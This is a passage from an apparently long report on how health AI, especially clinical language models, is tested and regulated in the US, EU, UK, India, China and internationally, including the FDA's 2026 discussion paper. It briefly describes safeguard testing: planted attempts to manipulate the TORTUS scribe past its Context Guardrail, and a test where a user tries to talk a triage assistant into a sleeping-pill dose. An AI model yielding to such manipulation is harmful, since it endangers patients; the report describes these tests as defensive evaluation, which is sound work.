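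More than 1,600 authorised AI devices are on the market, so a small group can cover only some of them. The contract is also limited to devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA regulates only a subset of health AI applications, and the two summarisers probably fall outside that subset.

#### ECRI's incident reports

ECRI's incident reporting network has collected reports of problems with medical technology since 1972, and ECRI has now extended it to AI, including chatbots and software that writes up visits. Anyone working in health care can report an error or a near miss, free and in confidence. ECRI investigates, tells the person who reported it what it found, and warns manufacturers, hospitals and regulators if it finds a hazard. The network had begun to receive AI reports by November 2026.

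ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. I would not quote the 9% as a national rate, because the sample is small and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond. The 35% is more interesting, because a reporting system will miss many errors if a third of the people in charge of safety cannot tell whether their AI made a mistake.

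Incident reports are useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody thought to test for. They cannot give a failure rate, because ECRI does not know how often people used each product without trouble. A summariser with 20 reports may be safer than one with five if hospitals use it ten times as much. Confidentiality encourages people to report, but it also means buyers see a problem only after ECRI decides to publish a warning.

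Schabacker also said that many hospitals protect themselves by requiring a clinician to review the AI's output, but that a quick glance at an X-ray satisfies this rule. He advised hospitals to decide in advance what the reviewer must check and who has the authority to take a tool out of use. A hospital could test its reviewers by adding a few known errors to practice cases and counting how many they catch.

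### Utah's sandbox and the AI that renews prescriptions

A sandbox lets a company try a product for a limited time while the state relaxes particular rules, in return for safeguards and regular reports. Hughes (2026), in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, describes states moving quickly to set up sandboxes for health AI while federal regulation stalls. CHAI's Brian Anderson told Hughes that the bigger obstacle is proving that the tools work.

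Utah has the most developed example. A 2024 law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with a company. The company must first show that it has the expertise and money to run a trial, that the likely benefits outweigh the risks, and that it has a plan to monitor harm. The office also consults the agency responsible for the relevant rules. The agreement then states which rules the state will relax, how many people or what uses the trial may cover, what safeguards apply and what the company must report. It lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it once.

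In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement that lets Doctronic's AI system renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each one. The system cannot write new prescriptions or renew painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder or injections. It asks the patient about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, then either renews the drug or passes the case to a doctor. Doctronic charges patients $4 per renewal. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the state tracks safety, timeliness, patients' adherence to treatment and cost.

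The first 250 reviews are a sensible start and will catch a system that is badly wrong, but they are a limited guarantee. If the doctors find no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, or 120 serious errors in 10,000 renewals. A few hundred routine renewals may not include cases such as interactions with unusual drugs or patients whose kidneys have started to fail.

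Doctronic's own research does not fill that gap. In a study of 500 urgent care visits, the company found that its system's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time, and its leading diagnosis 81% of the time. Urgent care patients come with a new complaint, whereas the danger in a prescription renewal is that a drug has become unsuitable for a patient who feels fine.

It would also be fairer to judge the system against usual care than against a perfect doctor. Clinics often renew long-term prescriptions in seconds, with little or no questioning, and some patients stop taking a drug because nobody renews it in time. The most useful trial would offer the AI at some clinics and ordinary renewals at others, then compare missed doses, harmful interactions and hospital visits. Utah's reporting duties could supply the data on AI renewals. Without the same data on ordinary renewals,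 the state may learn that few patients were harmed but not whether the AI did better than usual care.

A state can relax only its own law, so Utah's agreement would not excuse Doctronic from federal rules if the FDA considered the system a medical device. Texas has had a broader AI sandbox since January 2026, which allows trials of up to 36 months and requires quarterly reports on performance, risks and user feedback. Evidence gathered in the two states will be hard to combine unless they ask companies to measure the same things.

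### Overlaps, gaps and the case for several programmes

| Programme | What it examines | Whose data | Who pays | Public results | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACR accreditation | Facility's process | Facility's own | Probably facilities | Probably status only | Possibly some |
| Assess-AI | Imaging AI in use | Participating facilities | Facilities | No | Report drafting planned |
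| Heart Association laboratory | Products | Dandelion's partner health systems | Unclear | Unclear | No |
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | Hospital's process | Hospital's own | Hospitals | No | In general terms |
| URAC | Developer's or user's process | Applicant's own | Applicants | Accredited status | In general terms |
| CTA standard | Developer's test method | Developer's own | Developers | Up to developers | No |
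| Health AI Partnership | Hospital's process, with expert help | Hospital's own | Mainly grants | No product scores | If the site chooses one |
| NIH and MITRE pilot | Researchers' needs | NIH projects | NIH | Findings only | No product scores |
| ECRI's FDA contract | Devices in use | Volunteer hospitals | FDA | Dashboards planned | Only those that are devices |
| ECRI's incident network | Reported errors | People who report | Free to users | Warnings | Yes |
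| Utah's sandbox | Product in use | Company's patients | Company and state | State's findings | Yes |

Most of these programmes cover language models, but very few run one on test cases and score the answers. The Healthcare AI Challenge does this for radiology reports, and in Utah doctors check a language model's decisions on real patients. For models that summarise records, answer doctors' questions or sort patients' messages, the programmes mostly offer hospitals advice on how to organise their own tests.

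The duplication is worst in governance. ACR, the Joint Commission and URAC each ask for a committee, a policy, local testing and a monitoring plan. A hospital with a radiology department could end up describing the same committee to all three in slightly different forms. Each description takes time the same few people could spend grading summaries. Monitoring may also be duplicated, since a hospital could send results from one brain scan program to both ACR and ECRI.

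No programme publishes a comparison of competing clinical language products, keeps a shared set of secret test records for summarisers, or pools hospitals' error counts under one definition of a serious error. Retesting after an update mostly falls to the hospital, which may not know that the foundation model underneath its product has changed.

There is still a good case for several programmes. Radiologists know which missed findings are dangerous and already had registries to collect the data, so they could start sooner than a national body that had to learn every specialty. CHAI, by contrast, spent more than a year on rules for laboratories that were supposed to test everything. Separate programmes can also try different methods while nobody knows which works best, and the others can continue if one fails. Start-ups have less to fear from a dozen voluntary schemes than from one network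 led by their competitors and favoured by the government.

That argument is strongest where the programmes serve different purposes. When several sell similar certificates, a hospital or vendor can choose the one that is easiest to get, and an accreditor that depends on fees has a reason not to be the strictest. Small hospitals suffer most from the variety because they have the fewest staff to work out what each certificate means, and a vendor can show them a certificate for good governance as though it were a test result.

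Competing proficiency testing programmes for laboratories avoid much of this because federal regulations set most of the pass marks. The AI programmes have no such common rule, and none of the bodies that run them can impose one on the rest. The Joint Commission could come closest by asking all the hospitals it accredits to run the same 20 fictional records through any summariser they use and report how many planted errors and omissions got through. Twenty records would reveal little about rare mistakes at one hospital, but results from several hundred hospitals would show which products, versions and settings leave out details such as a penicillin allergy.

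## Regulators outside the United States and international bodies, 2023 to 2026

Authorities outside the United States have some powers that their US counterparts lack. European Union (EU) law requires outside assessment of more clinical software than US law does, and most British hospitals belong to the National Health Service (NHS), which could ask every vendor to use the same test. Neither the EU nor the NHS has yet produced a common test of clinical language models. China has a platform that scores competing models on the same questions, and India is building one. International bodies have mostly published principles.

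### The European Union

An AI product for diagnosis or treatment usually has to satisfy two EU laws. The Medical Device Regulation has applied since 2021 and covers the safety and performance of medical devices. The AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, adds requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk, though most of these requirements do not apply yet. An AI medical device is high-risk if the device rules require a notified body to assess it.

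Most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs a notified body, because the device regulation puts it in class IIa or higher. US law exempts some of the same software when it advises a doctor who can check its reasoning. Software that only summarises a record might fall outside both EU regimes if its maker gives it no medical purpose. ICT&health's *The EU AI Omnibus cuts deadlines, but not bureaucracy* reports that AI scribes, which write up visits as they happen, could count as low-risk administrative software, but that many providers are delaying their use because the rules are uncertain.

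#### What notified bodies check

A notified body reviews the manufacturer's technical file, clinical evidence and quality system. For high-risk AI, the AI Act also requires it to check how the manufacturer chose its data, how accurate and robust the system is, and how people will supervise it. The Act as adopted in 2024 gives the notified body access to the training and test data. If the manufacturer's tests do not satisfy the notified body, the notified body must run its own. This would be an improvement on the PIP implant case, where the notified body relied on documents.

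However, neither law specifies which test to use, so two makers of similar products could both get certificates after using quite different cases and rubrics. The Act requires the European Commission to encourage common benchmarks, and European standards bodies are supposed to turn its general requirements into ones that manufacturers can measure.

#### The delay to 2028

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk AI, which had been due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 (Baker McKenzie, *Medical Device AI in Limbo*, 2026). Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) gives the absence of many standards and guidelines as a key reason for the proposal.

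The European Parliament's March 2026 amendments, described in IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, would have gone further, moving product laws such as the device regulation to a part of the AI Act where few of its requirements apply directly. Negotiators did not adopt this for medical devices in their early May deal. AI devices stay in the high-risk class, as Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains, but the requirements will not apply to them until 2 August 2028. The agreed amendments were law by October 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU Digital Omnibus* (2026).

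Device makers got the delay they had asked for, but MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* notes that they still face parallel requirements under both laws. The rules could change again before 2028. DQS's *The "Stop-the-Clock" Mechanism Takes Shape* describes a separate proposal from the Commission's health department that would take AI devices out of the high-risk class unless the Commission later put them back.

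Baker McKenzie's lawyers argue that targeted guidance under the device rules could address many concerns about AI, though they accept that the AI Act covers bias and training data more explicitly. For a hospital, the lack of standards matters more than which law they would fall under. Without an agreed test, a notified body would have to judge each manufacturer's method separately, even if it had new powers, and a hospital could not compare its conclusions with those of another notified body.

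#### Publicly funded testing

The EU also helps pay for testing. TEF-Health, a network of testing facilities for health AI and robotics, started in 2023 with about €60 million from the EU and national governments for five years. Around 50 hospitals, universities and technical institutes in nine countries take part, led by the Charité hospital in Berlin. A developer can ask them to run its model on clinical data, test its robot in a realistic setting or help the company prepare for assessment by a notified body. Small companies can use the services at reduced prices.

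TEF-Health is the nearest European equivalent of the laboratories CHAI planned, and its subsidy removes one of CHAI's problems by making tests affordable for start-ups. But developers choose what to have tested, and taking part does not oblige them to publish bad results. Two summariser vendors could both use TEF-Health and receive scores from different hospitals in different languages. The funders could make the discount conditional on using a common set of cases and publishing the score, which would give hospitals a comparison much like NIST's for face recognition. Somebody would first have to write the cases, and then keep them up to date.

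### The United Kingdom's AI Airlock

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, runs a sandbox called the AI Airlock to find out where its rules fit AI badly. Developers work with the regulator, the NHS and outside experts on a problem, and some also test their products. Of 40 applicants to the first round, five took part and four finished, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report*.

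The second round of the MHRA's AI Airlock ran from April 2025 to March 2026 and took seven of 51 applicants. Four of the seven took part only in workshop discussions (*AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report*, 2026). The other three also did tests. The MHRA helped frame the questions and advised on methods, but the developers carried out all the testing and analysis themselves (*AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*, 2026). The results are therefore closer to a vendor's own study with expert advice than to an independent assessment.

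#### Tests of the TORTUS scribe

UK clinicians already use TORTUS, an AI scribe that transcribes a consultation and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a clinical note or referral letter. The clinician has to review the document before it goes into the record. The developer, TORTUS AI, wanted to know how often the model did more than document the visit, for instance by adding a diagnosis the doctor never made. A scribe that does this has begun to function as a different kind of device.

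TORTUS AI tested two safeguards, first in a virtual environment and then in a shadow run on real consultations. The first safeguard, the Shell, looks for invented content in a draft note and removes it. The second, the Context Guardrail, checks any extra text the clinician types, to block instructions that would make the model act outside its purpose. The company measured how many chunks of text went out of scope and the precision of the notes, which is roughly the share of their content that the consultation supports.

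| Measure | Virtual tests | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope chunks without the Shell | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Out-of-scope chunks with the Shell | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Precision with the Shell | 0.998 | 0.989 |

The Shell clearly helped, but it left more than four times as many out-of-scope chunks in real use as in the virtual tests. The Context Guardrail worked well in the virtual tests, where the company had planted many attempts to manipulate the model. It made no significant difference to real notes, because clinicians rarely try to manipulate their scribe. A buyer who saw only the virtual results would have overestimated both safeguards.

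The unit of measurement matters even more. The MHRA reports possible out-of-scope content in about 39% of real notes without safeguards and 20% with them, which is compatible with the rates of 2.9% and 1.3% per chunk. If a note had 17 chunks and each had an independent 2.9% chance of going out of scope, then 1 − 0.971¹⁷, or 39%, of notes would contain at least one such chunk. At 1.3% per chunk, the share would be 20%. A shared test therefore has to specify the unit as well as the rubric, because otherwise one vendor could truthfully advertise 1.3% while a competitor with an equally good product reported 20%.

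These figures do not show how many patients the scribe might harm. Some of the extra content was probably harmless, and the MHRA calls it only "possible" out-of-scope output. The case study's appendices include a prompt for measuring drift, so a language model probably did at least some of the scoring. Airlock participants suggested combining how often errors occur with how serious they are.

Workshop participants also discussed what to compare an AI scribe with. Some experts wanted fewer than one error in 100, but clinicians admitted that they could not guarantee 99% accuracy in their own notes, which is a fair point in the scribe's favour. But participants also expected clinicians to check less carefully as they got used to a product that was nearly always right. A hospital might detect this early by tracking how long clinicians spend on each review and how much they edit.

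TORTUS is a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, so its maker certified it without an outside assessment. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* quotes MHRA guidance that certain products are not medical devices if they are intended solely to transcribe or summarise clinical conversations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A British hospital buying a scribe may therefore depend on vendors' claims, much as the American hospital choosing a summariser does.

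#### Retesting a summariser after an update

Another Airlock product, NHS England's Safe Summarisation, drafts hospital discharge summaries. Its team used the sandbox to work out how to change a language model product safely (Templeman-Coleman, 2026, *Exploring the future of Medical Device regulation with the MHRA’s AI Airlock*). The team wrote a predetermined change control plan, which lists the updates a developer expects to make and the evidence each one needs.

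The plan covers changes to the prompt, the reference data, the foundation model and the monitoring, and a person has to sign off each change. For a new version of the foundation model, for example, the plan identifies which measures the update could affect, such as invented facts or missing information, and the team cannot switch until the new version passes the checks on them. The hospital would keep using the same measures for routine monitoring, so it could compare performance before and after the update.

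Part of this work used automated scores, but the MHRA concluded that an AI grader was not a sufficient safeguard on its own and that clinicians had to calibrate it. How much retesting a new foundation model needs also depends on how different it is from the old one. A new version from the same family might be a minor change, and a model that reasons differently a major one. This is the most concrete approach to updates in any of these programmes, and US hospitals could adopt it without waiting for a regulator.

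However, UK law may not require much of it. Draft regulations published in 2026 would give these plans formal status only for devices that need approval from an outside body, which would exclude Class I products such as TORTUS.

#### A national reference dataset

The Airlock also produced a proposal closer to a shared test. Panakeia, whose software examines microscope slides of bowel cancer, suggested that a national reference dataset should include ordinary and borderline cases, patients from varied backgrounds, and slides from laboratories with different scanners and stains. A body that runs external quality assessment (the British term for proficiency testing) took part in the discussion.

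The MHRA agreed that manufacturers must not use the same data to develop a product and to benchmark it. It also warned that a national dataset could go out of date and might not replace testing at the hospital that will use the product. Participants did not settle who would own and maintain the dataset. A reference set for language models would raise the same questions, and removing patients' details from the text would be an added difficulty.

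### The UK's national commission

In September 2025 the MHRA set up an independent National Commission to advise it on regulating AI in health care. More than 12,000 patients, clinicians and others gave their views. In an earlier consultation that HTN describes, 73% of respondents disagreed that existing rules were enough to ensure safety and performance. The commission made 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026).

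The commission's best-known idea is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to the L-plates on learner drivers' cars. Hospitals able to supervise a new model closely would use it first, under tight limits, and the MHRA would grant fuller authorisation once the model had performed well. This would produce evidence from real care, which stored records cannot provide. But the first hospitals would be those with the most staff and expertise, and a model that did well there might do worse at a hospital with fewer people to check it.

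The commission also wants anyone to be able to look up safety information, including harmful incidents, about a specific AI device. Buyers would also need to know how widely hospitals used each device, as with ECRI's incident reports. *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (Robinson, 2026) lists a further recommendation that devices in use should be identifiable by version. Without version information, an investigator could not tell whether incident reports concerned the current version or an earlier one that the vendor had since fixed.

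The commission also recommended that contracts between vendors and hospitals state who manages which risks, so that front-line staff do not have to manage all of them, and that the MHRA be able to fine manufacturers that break the law. It thought some self-certified Class I products needed more oversight before hospitals used them.

The government now has to turn the recommendations into rules. The MHRA promised to publish draft guidance by December 2026 on changes to AI devices, and to consult in 2027 on which products count as devices and which class they belong to (Healthcare Today, *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full*, 2026). The consultation is probably the most important step for a hospital buying a summariser, because it could bring such products under the MHRA's authority. A third round of the Airlock, which will focus on monitoring devices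 after sale, opened for applications on the day of the government's response (Health Research Authority, *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published*, 2026).

These measures mostly concern how the MHRA authorises and monitors each product, and would not by themselves subject competing products to the same test. They also depend heavily on staff. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which did research for the commission, said the main question would be whether the NHS had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed.

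### Testing platforms in India and China

India launched BODH, a national platform for testing health AI, at a summit in February 2026. The Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur developed it with the National Health Authority, which runs India's public health insurance scheme and digital health programme. The government's Press Information Bureau describes BODH as a structured way to test and validate AI before large-scale use.

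The two organisations had agreed to build BODH in 2024. Ang reports in *India to harness ABDM data to develop public AI* that they promised publicly verifiable benchmarks based on data from the digital health programme. They also planned to guard against statistical dredging, which means trying many analyses until one happens to look good. BODH could make dredging harder by limiting how often developers submit models, as NIST does.

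Accounts of the platform's design leave some doubt about what it does. Millennium Post's *Health Minister JP Nadda launches BODH AI at India AI Impact Summit* says that developers can train models where the data are kept and take away only the refined weights, without seeing patients' records. This would protect privacy better than handing over the records, but less well than releasing only test scores. If developers both train and test models on the platform, its managers will have to keep the training and test data separate.

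BODH seems to be at an early stage. Rediff's *How India Is Leading The Way In Health AI Benchmarking* (2026) reported in May, three months after the launch, that officials were still developing it and expected it to improve AI for handling insurance claims. India's national strategy for health AI, released with BODH, is guidance, not law, according to IMPRI's *SAHI and BODH*. The National Health Authority could still put strong pressure on developers by refusing to use any claims software that had not taken the test. The authority would then be both a tester and a major buyer, which no US programme is.

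China already has a working benchmark for medical language models, MedBench, which is closer to a shared test than any of the European programmes. But most of its material is in Chinese and reflects Chinese practice, so a hospital in Madrid could learn fairly little from a good score.

### The World Health Organization and other international bodies

In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in several kinds of data, such as text and images. The guidance makes more than 40 recommendations, including that governments assign a regulator to assess these models for health care. It also recommends that, once a model is in wide use, independent auditors check its effects and publish the results separately for groups such as older or disabled people. Few governments had anything like this at the time. The WHO cannot require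 governments to adopt the recommendations, and it does not test models itself.

From 2018 to 2023, the WHO and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, ran a focus group on AI for health. Its founders wanted an international benchmarking platform that would run developers' models on hidden test data. The focus group had more than 20 topic groups, on subjects such as skin disease and snakebite, and each was to define a task, collect cases and choose the scoring method.

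In the group on symptom checkers, companies with competing products worked together on a common format for cases and answers and built a small demonstration with artificial patients and toy models. It showed that the software could work, but a real comparison needed thousands of cases with diagnoses that doctors from several countries accepted. The focus group relied largely on volunteers, could not require anyone to supply data or submit a product, and had no permanent staff to keep a secret test set current for years.

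The focus group on AI for health run by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) produced a prototype platform, trial audits and a large collection of guidance. Some of its work informed the WHO's 2023 publication on regulating health AI. In July 2023 the two agencies replaced the group with the Global Initiative on AI for Health, a broader programme they run with the World Intellectual Property Organization. The platform never became a testing service that regulators or hospitals routinely use. The Coalition for Health AI's laboratories later had a similar problem, because both projects designed a testing institution before they had a finished test that someone was willing to pay for.

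The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has had more success with a smaller aim. Its members include regulators from the US, the EU, the UK, Japan and China. In January 2025 it published ten principles of good machine learning practice. Under these principles, developers should, for example, keep test data separate from training data, use data from patients who represent those the device is meant for, and measure how well the clinician and the AI perform together. The forum has also consulted on what a plan for future updates should contain.

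Shared principles save manufacturers work because regulators in different countries can ask for similar evidence. They also help hospitals spot poor studies. But they do not make two vendors' scores comparable, because the IMDRF does not choose the test cases or the scoring rubric.

HealthAI, a non-profit in Geneva, has a network through which national regulators share warnings about AI tools and get help setting up their own validation systems. The MHRA joined in 2025 as the first member. Leaders of HealthAI and CHAI were also on the UK's national commission, according to Neowin's *UK launches National Commission to accelerate NHS access to AI*. A shared warning could be very useful when an update causes the same fault in many countries at once. Sharing warnings this way would require regulators to record product versions in the same way, which the UK has only just decided to do.

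| Body or programme | Tests it runs | Whose data | Same test for competing products? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU notified bodies | Mostly review manufacturers' tests | Manufacturer's | No |
| TEF-Health | Tests for individual developers | Mainly partner institutions' | No |
| UK AI Airlock | None; developers test with MHRA advice | Developer's or NHS | No |
| BODH, India | Benchmarks, still in development | Indian health data | Planned |
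| MedBench, China | Benchmark in use | Chinese questions and cases | Yes |
| WHO and ITU focus group | Prototype only | Volunteers' and artificial cases | Planned, never in routine use |
| WHO guidance and IMDRF principles | None | None | No |
| HealthAI | None; regulators share information | National regulators' | No |

### Using one country's results in another

Under the AI Act, the data behind a high-risk system must reflect the geographical setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. This implies that reusing test results from another country will not always be safe, even though it would spare small countries from repeating work that large ones had already done.

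Language is the most obvious barrier, but medical records and guidelines also differ between countries that share a language. British records say paracetamol where American ones say acetaminophen, and a normal haemoglobin of 135 g/L in Britain is reported as 13.5 g/dL in the US. Because guidelines differ, a summary that gets full marks in the US for mentioning a drug might lose marks in Britain for treating it as the first choice. Physicians had to deal with such differences when they adapted HealthBench to Japan.

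Differences in patient mix between countries are easier to account for if testers report results by group. A hypothetical program that detects 92% of skin cancers on lighter skin and 78% on darker skin would find 90.6% of cancers overall in a country where 90% of patients with cancer have lighter skin, and 83.6% in a country where only 40% do. The second country could calculate its overall rate from the first country's results without running a test, provided that the detection rate for each group was the same in both countries. Those rates could differ if the countries used different cameras or if patients in one country went to the doctor later.

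DeepX Health, whose software helps to sort skin lesions by urgency, asked in the Airlock whether foreign data could support monitoring in the UK, where data on some groups are scarce. DeepX took part only in workshop discussions, so the Airlock produced no test result that answers the question. Foreign data would at least be better than a UK average that included hardly any patients with darker skin.

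A country can also use a small local sample to check whether a foreign result seems to hold. Suppose a large Canadian test found serious errors in 1 in 1,000 summaries, and a hospital in New Zealand then checked 300 of its own. If the hospital's true error rate were also 1 in 1,000, it would have less than a 4% chance of finding two or more serious errors. If its true rate were 1 in 100, the chance would be about 80%. Finding two or more would therefore be a reasonable warning that the Canadian result does not apply there, although 300 cases are far too few to prove that errors are as rare as 1 in 1,000. Similarly, an international guideline from 1998 allows drug regulators to accept foreign trials together with a smaller "bridging" study in their own population.

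A test's method usually transfers to another country better than its scores do. New Zealand could reuse the Canadian software, the definition of a serious error and the technique of planting a penicillin allergy in a record, and have its own doctors rewrite the cases. India might have to rewrite them several times because it has 22 officially recognised languages. A model that summarises English notes well may do much worse when a patient's history is in Tamil.

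## The FDA's 2026 proposal for testing generative AI devices and the responses to it

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on regulating medical devices that generate text or other content. It has not settled on a method for testing them, but Michelle Tarver, who heads its device centre, said in the FDA's announcement that the eventual approach could be "a potential model for regulators around the world". The paper covers only medical devices, so it would not directly help the hospital choosing between two record summarisers. But the FDA asked whether independent bodies should keep secret test cases, run tests and grade answers, and a body that did this for devices could offer similar tests for other software.

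### The meetings and the measurement plan that came first

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, devoted its first meeting, on 20 and 21 November 2024, to generative AI. According to an FDA summary of the first day, Aldo Badano, an FDA scientist, compared three ways to evaluate these products. Standard datasets allow large comparisons, but a model can become too closely fitted to them. Experts can adapt to almost any answer, but they are expensive and subjective. Automated graders need careful oversight, partly because information can leak between the grader and the model it grades.

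On the second day, the radiologist Keith Dreyer suggested that the FDA consider giving duties to "deployers", the hospitals and practices that use a product. According to the FDA's summary, he wanted each site to validate the product locally and any change in the underlying foundation model to be checked separately. Others at the meeting disagreed about where, and whether, the FDA should step in, RAPS reported. Patients wanted to know when AI was used in their care, according to MedTech Dive. The committee met again in November 2025 to discuss digital mental health devices, some of which hold long conversations with vulnerable people.

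In July 2025, between the two meetings, the White House published its AI Action Plan. The plan recommended that NIST lead federal work on the science of measuring and evaluating AI models, together with the Department of Energy and other science agencies. It also recommended that NIST bring companies, researchers and officials together to speed up national standards in particular fields, including health care. NIST is a sensible choice because it has long experience with hidden test data in face recognition. However, the plan gave NIST no authority over medical products, and NIST would need doctors from elsewhere to write and grade clinical cases.

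The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI devices is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy, according to its web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Many companies had expected the agency's next step to be draft guidance. The FDA left open whether it already has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) compares the paper with the agency's earlier work on AI devices, which began with a discussion paper in 2019, followed by an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later.

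### Placing a triage assistant on the risk grid

The FDA is considering a new testing method because nobody can test every input to a generative product or every answer it might give. In a passage quoted by Digital Health Insights, the agency doubts that methods for software with "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" will suit these devices. The new method would be closer to how medicine assesses doctors, who also qualify without being tested on every case they will later see.

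Suppose a company uses another firm's foundation model to build a triage app for adults at home. A user describes symptoms, and the app asks questions and then advises the user to call an ambulance, see a doctor within a day or rest. The legal exclusion for decision support covers software for professionals, so this app is probably a device.

The FDA would first place a generative AI device on a grid according to how independently it acts and how much harm, from limited to severe, could follow if someone relied on a wrong answer. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing the user to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting alone.

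One product can occupy several places on the grid. If an assistant tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance, it is directing the user to act, and wrong advice could kill. If the same user asks about poison ivy and the assistant suggests hydrocortisone cream, a mistake would matter much less. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the FDA would look at how realistic conversations develop, since a chat can begin with general information and end with an instruction. Adding a line that tells the user to talk to a doctor would not make the instruction less directive. The FDA is also considering whether software for patients is riskier than software for professionals, because patients are less able to spot an error.

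The grid gives the company only a rough idea of what it would have to prove. Covington points out that the FDA has not said how much evidence each region requires or how the grid relates to the three legal classes of device. The company would know that its chest pain advice belongs near the top of the grid, but not whether it would need 300 test conversations or 30,000.

### The ten benchmarking elements

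The first stage of testing takes place away from patients. The FDA would test the finished product, including its prompts, safeguards and user interface, not just the foundation model. It has proposed ten elements to test, and each company would use those that suit its device. The right-hand column below gives an example test of the triage assistant for each element.

| Group | Element | Possible test |
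|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising danger and escalating | A user reports indigestion, then mentions jaw pain four messages later |
| Safety | Staying within scope | A user tries to talk the assistant into recommending a sleeping pill dose |
| Safety | Admitting uncertainty and deferring | Symptoms could be a migraine or a stroke |
| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge | A user on chemotherapy has a fever |
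| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | A woman with abdominal pain has not mentioned whether she could be pregnant |
| Clinical proficiency | Handling quantities | A user enters a temperature of 102 without a unit |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | A frightened user with limited literacy needs clear instructions |
| Generalisability | Robustness | The same symptoms appear in a different order, over repeated runs |
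| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Users describe the same pain in different dialects |
| Agentic conduct | Planning and using tools safely | The assistant tries to book an appointment and the booking system fails |

The last row applies only if the assistant can take actions of its own. For the first row, the FDA would count needless alarms as well as missed emergencies. An assistant that sent everybody to hospital would never miss a heart attack, but would waste people's time and fill emergency departments.

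Someone still has to decide how to weigh missed emergencies against unnecessary trips to hospital. If 20 of 1,000 users have an emergency, one assistant might recognise 19 of the emergencies and send 150 other people to hospital, while a competitor recognises 18 and sends 50. The first is better only if catching one more emergency is worth 100 more unnecessary trips. If each company chose its own weighting, each could truthfully report that its assistant scored higher.

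The FDA uses "benchmarking" to mean well-defined, published and reusable tests, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, though a company could also write tests for its own product. The agency recognises the weaknesses of public tests, including contamination and saturation. It is also interested in simulated patients, which would make it cheap to run thousands of conversations. But a simulated patient may describe a heart attack in textbook terms when a real one might complain only of feeling tired, and the FDA asks how companies should account for such differences.

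#### Independent graders

Under the approach the FDA is considering, a company would set the scope of testing, the scoring rubric, the graders and the pass mark in advance (Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026)). This would prevent the company from changing the rules after seeing a poor result. The rubric would have to be based on clinical guidelines or validated by experts.

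Graders, whether human or AI, would have to be independent of both the company that makes the device and the developer of the foundation model. The triage company, for example, could not have its own doctors grade the conversations. But it would apparently still choose its graders, which leaves it some room to favour lenient ones. Using a common panel for all triage products would remove that choice.

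Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance for AI devices, welcomes AI graders because they save experts' time. It suggests having people label, say, 1,000 of 10,000 reports and training a language model on those labels to grade the rest. This could work well for common faults, but if 1% of the reports contained a serious error, the labelled set would include only about ten of them. If a grader caught eight of those ten, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so the labelled set would also need many planted errors.

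### Five ways to confirm performance in care

The second stage is clinical confirmation, because a benchmark may not predict how well a product works with real users. The FDA lists five approaches to this, and a riskier device would generally need a more demanding one.

1. In a retrospective evaluation, the company runs the device on stored inputs from real patients. For the triage assistant these might be transcripts of calls to a nurse advice line.
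2. A shadow deployment runs the device silently on live cases. The assistant could follow calls as they happen, and researchers could compare its advice with the nurse's.
3. Standardised patients are trained actors who play a case. They could type to the assistant as a person with early appendicitis might.
4. In clinician adjudication, doctors judge how the device handled real cases.
5. A prospective study would, in its strongest form, assign some people at random to the assistant and others to the usual service.

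The first two would miss an important part of a triage assistant's job, which is deciding what to ask. A transcript contains answers only to the questions the nurse asked. If the assistant would have asked about a recent long flight, which raises the risk of a blood clot, but the nurse did not, the transcript would not contain the caller's answer. If the nurse had already asked all the right questions, the assistant would look better than it would alone. Actors can answer anything, but they know the case and are not frightened or in pain. A good result in shadow mode should therefore count for less for a product that interviews patients than for one that reads scans.

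The FDA does not expect every device to need a prospective study. It asks how companies should set sample sizes and what they should compare a device with. The options include the consensus of a panel of clinicians, a typical clinician, and the care a patient would probably have received without the device. Where a professional uses the output, it may be right to test the person and the software together.

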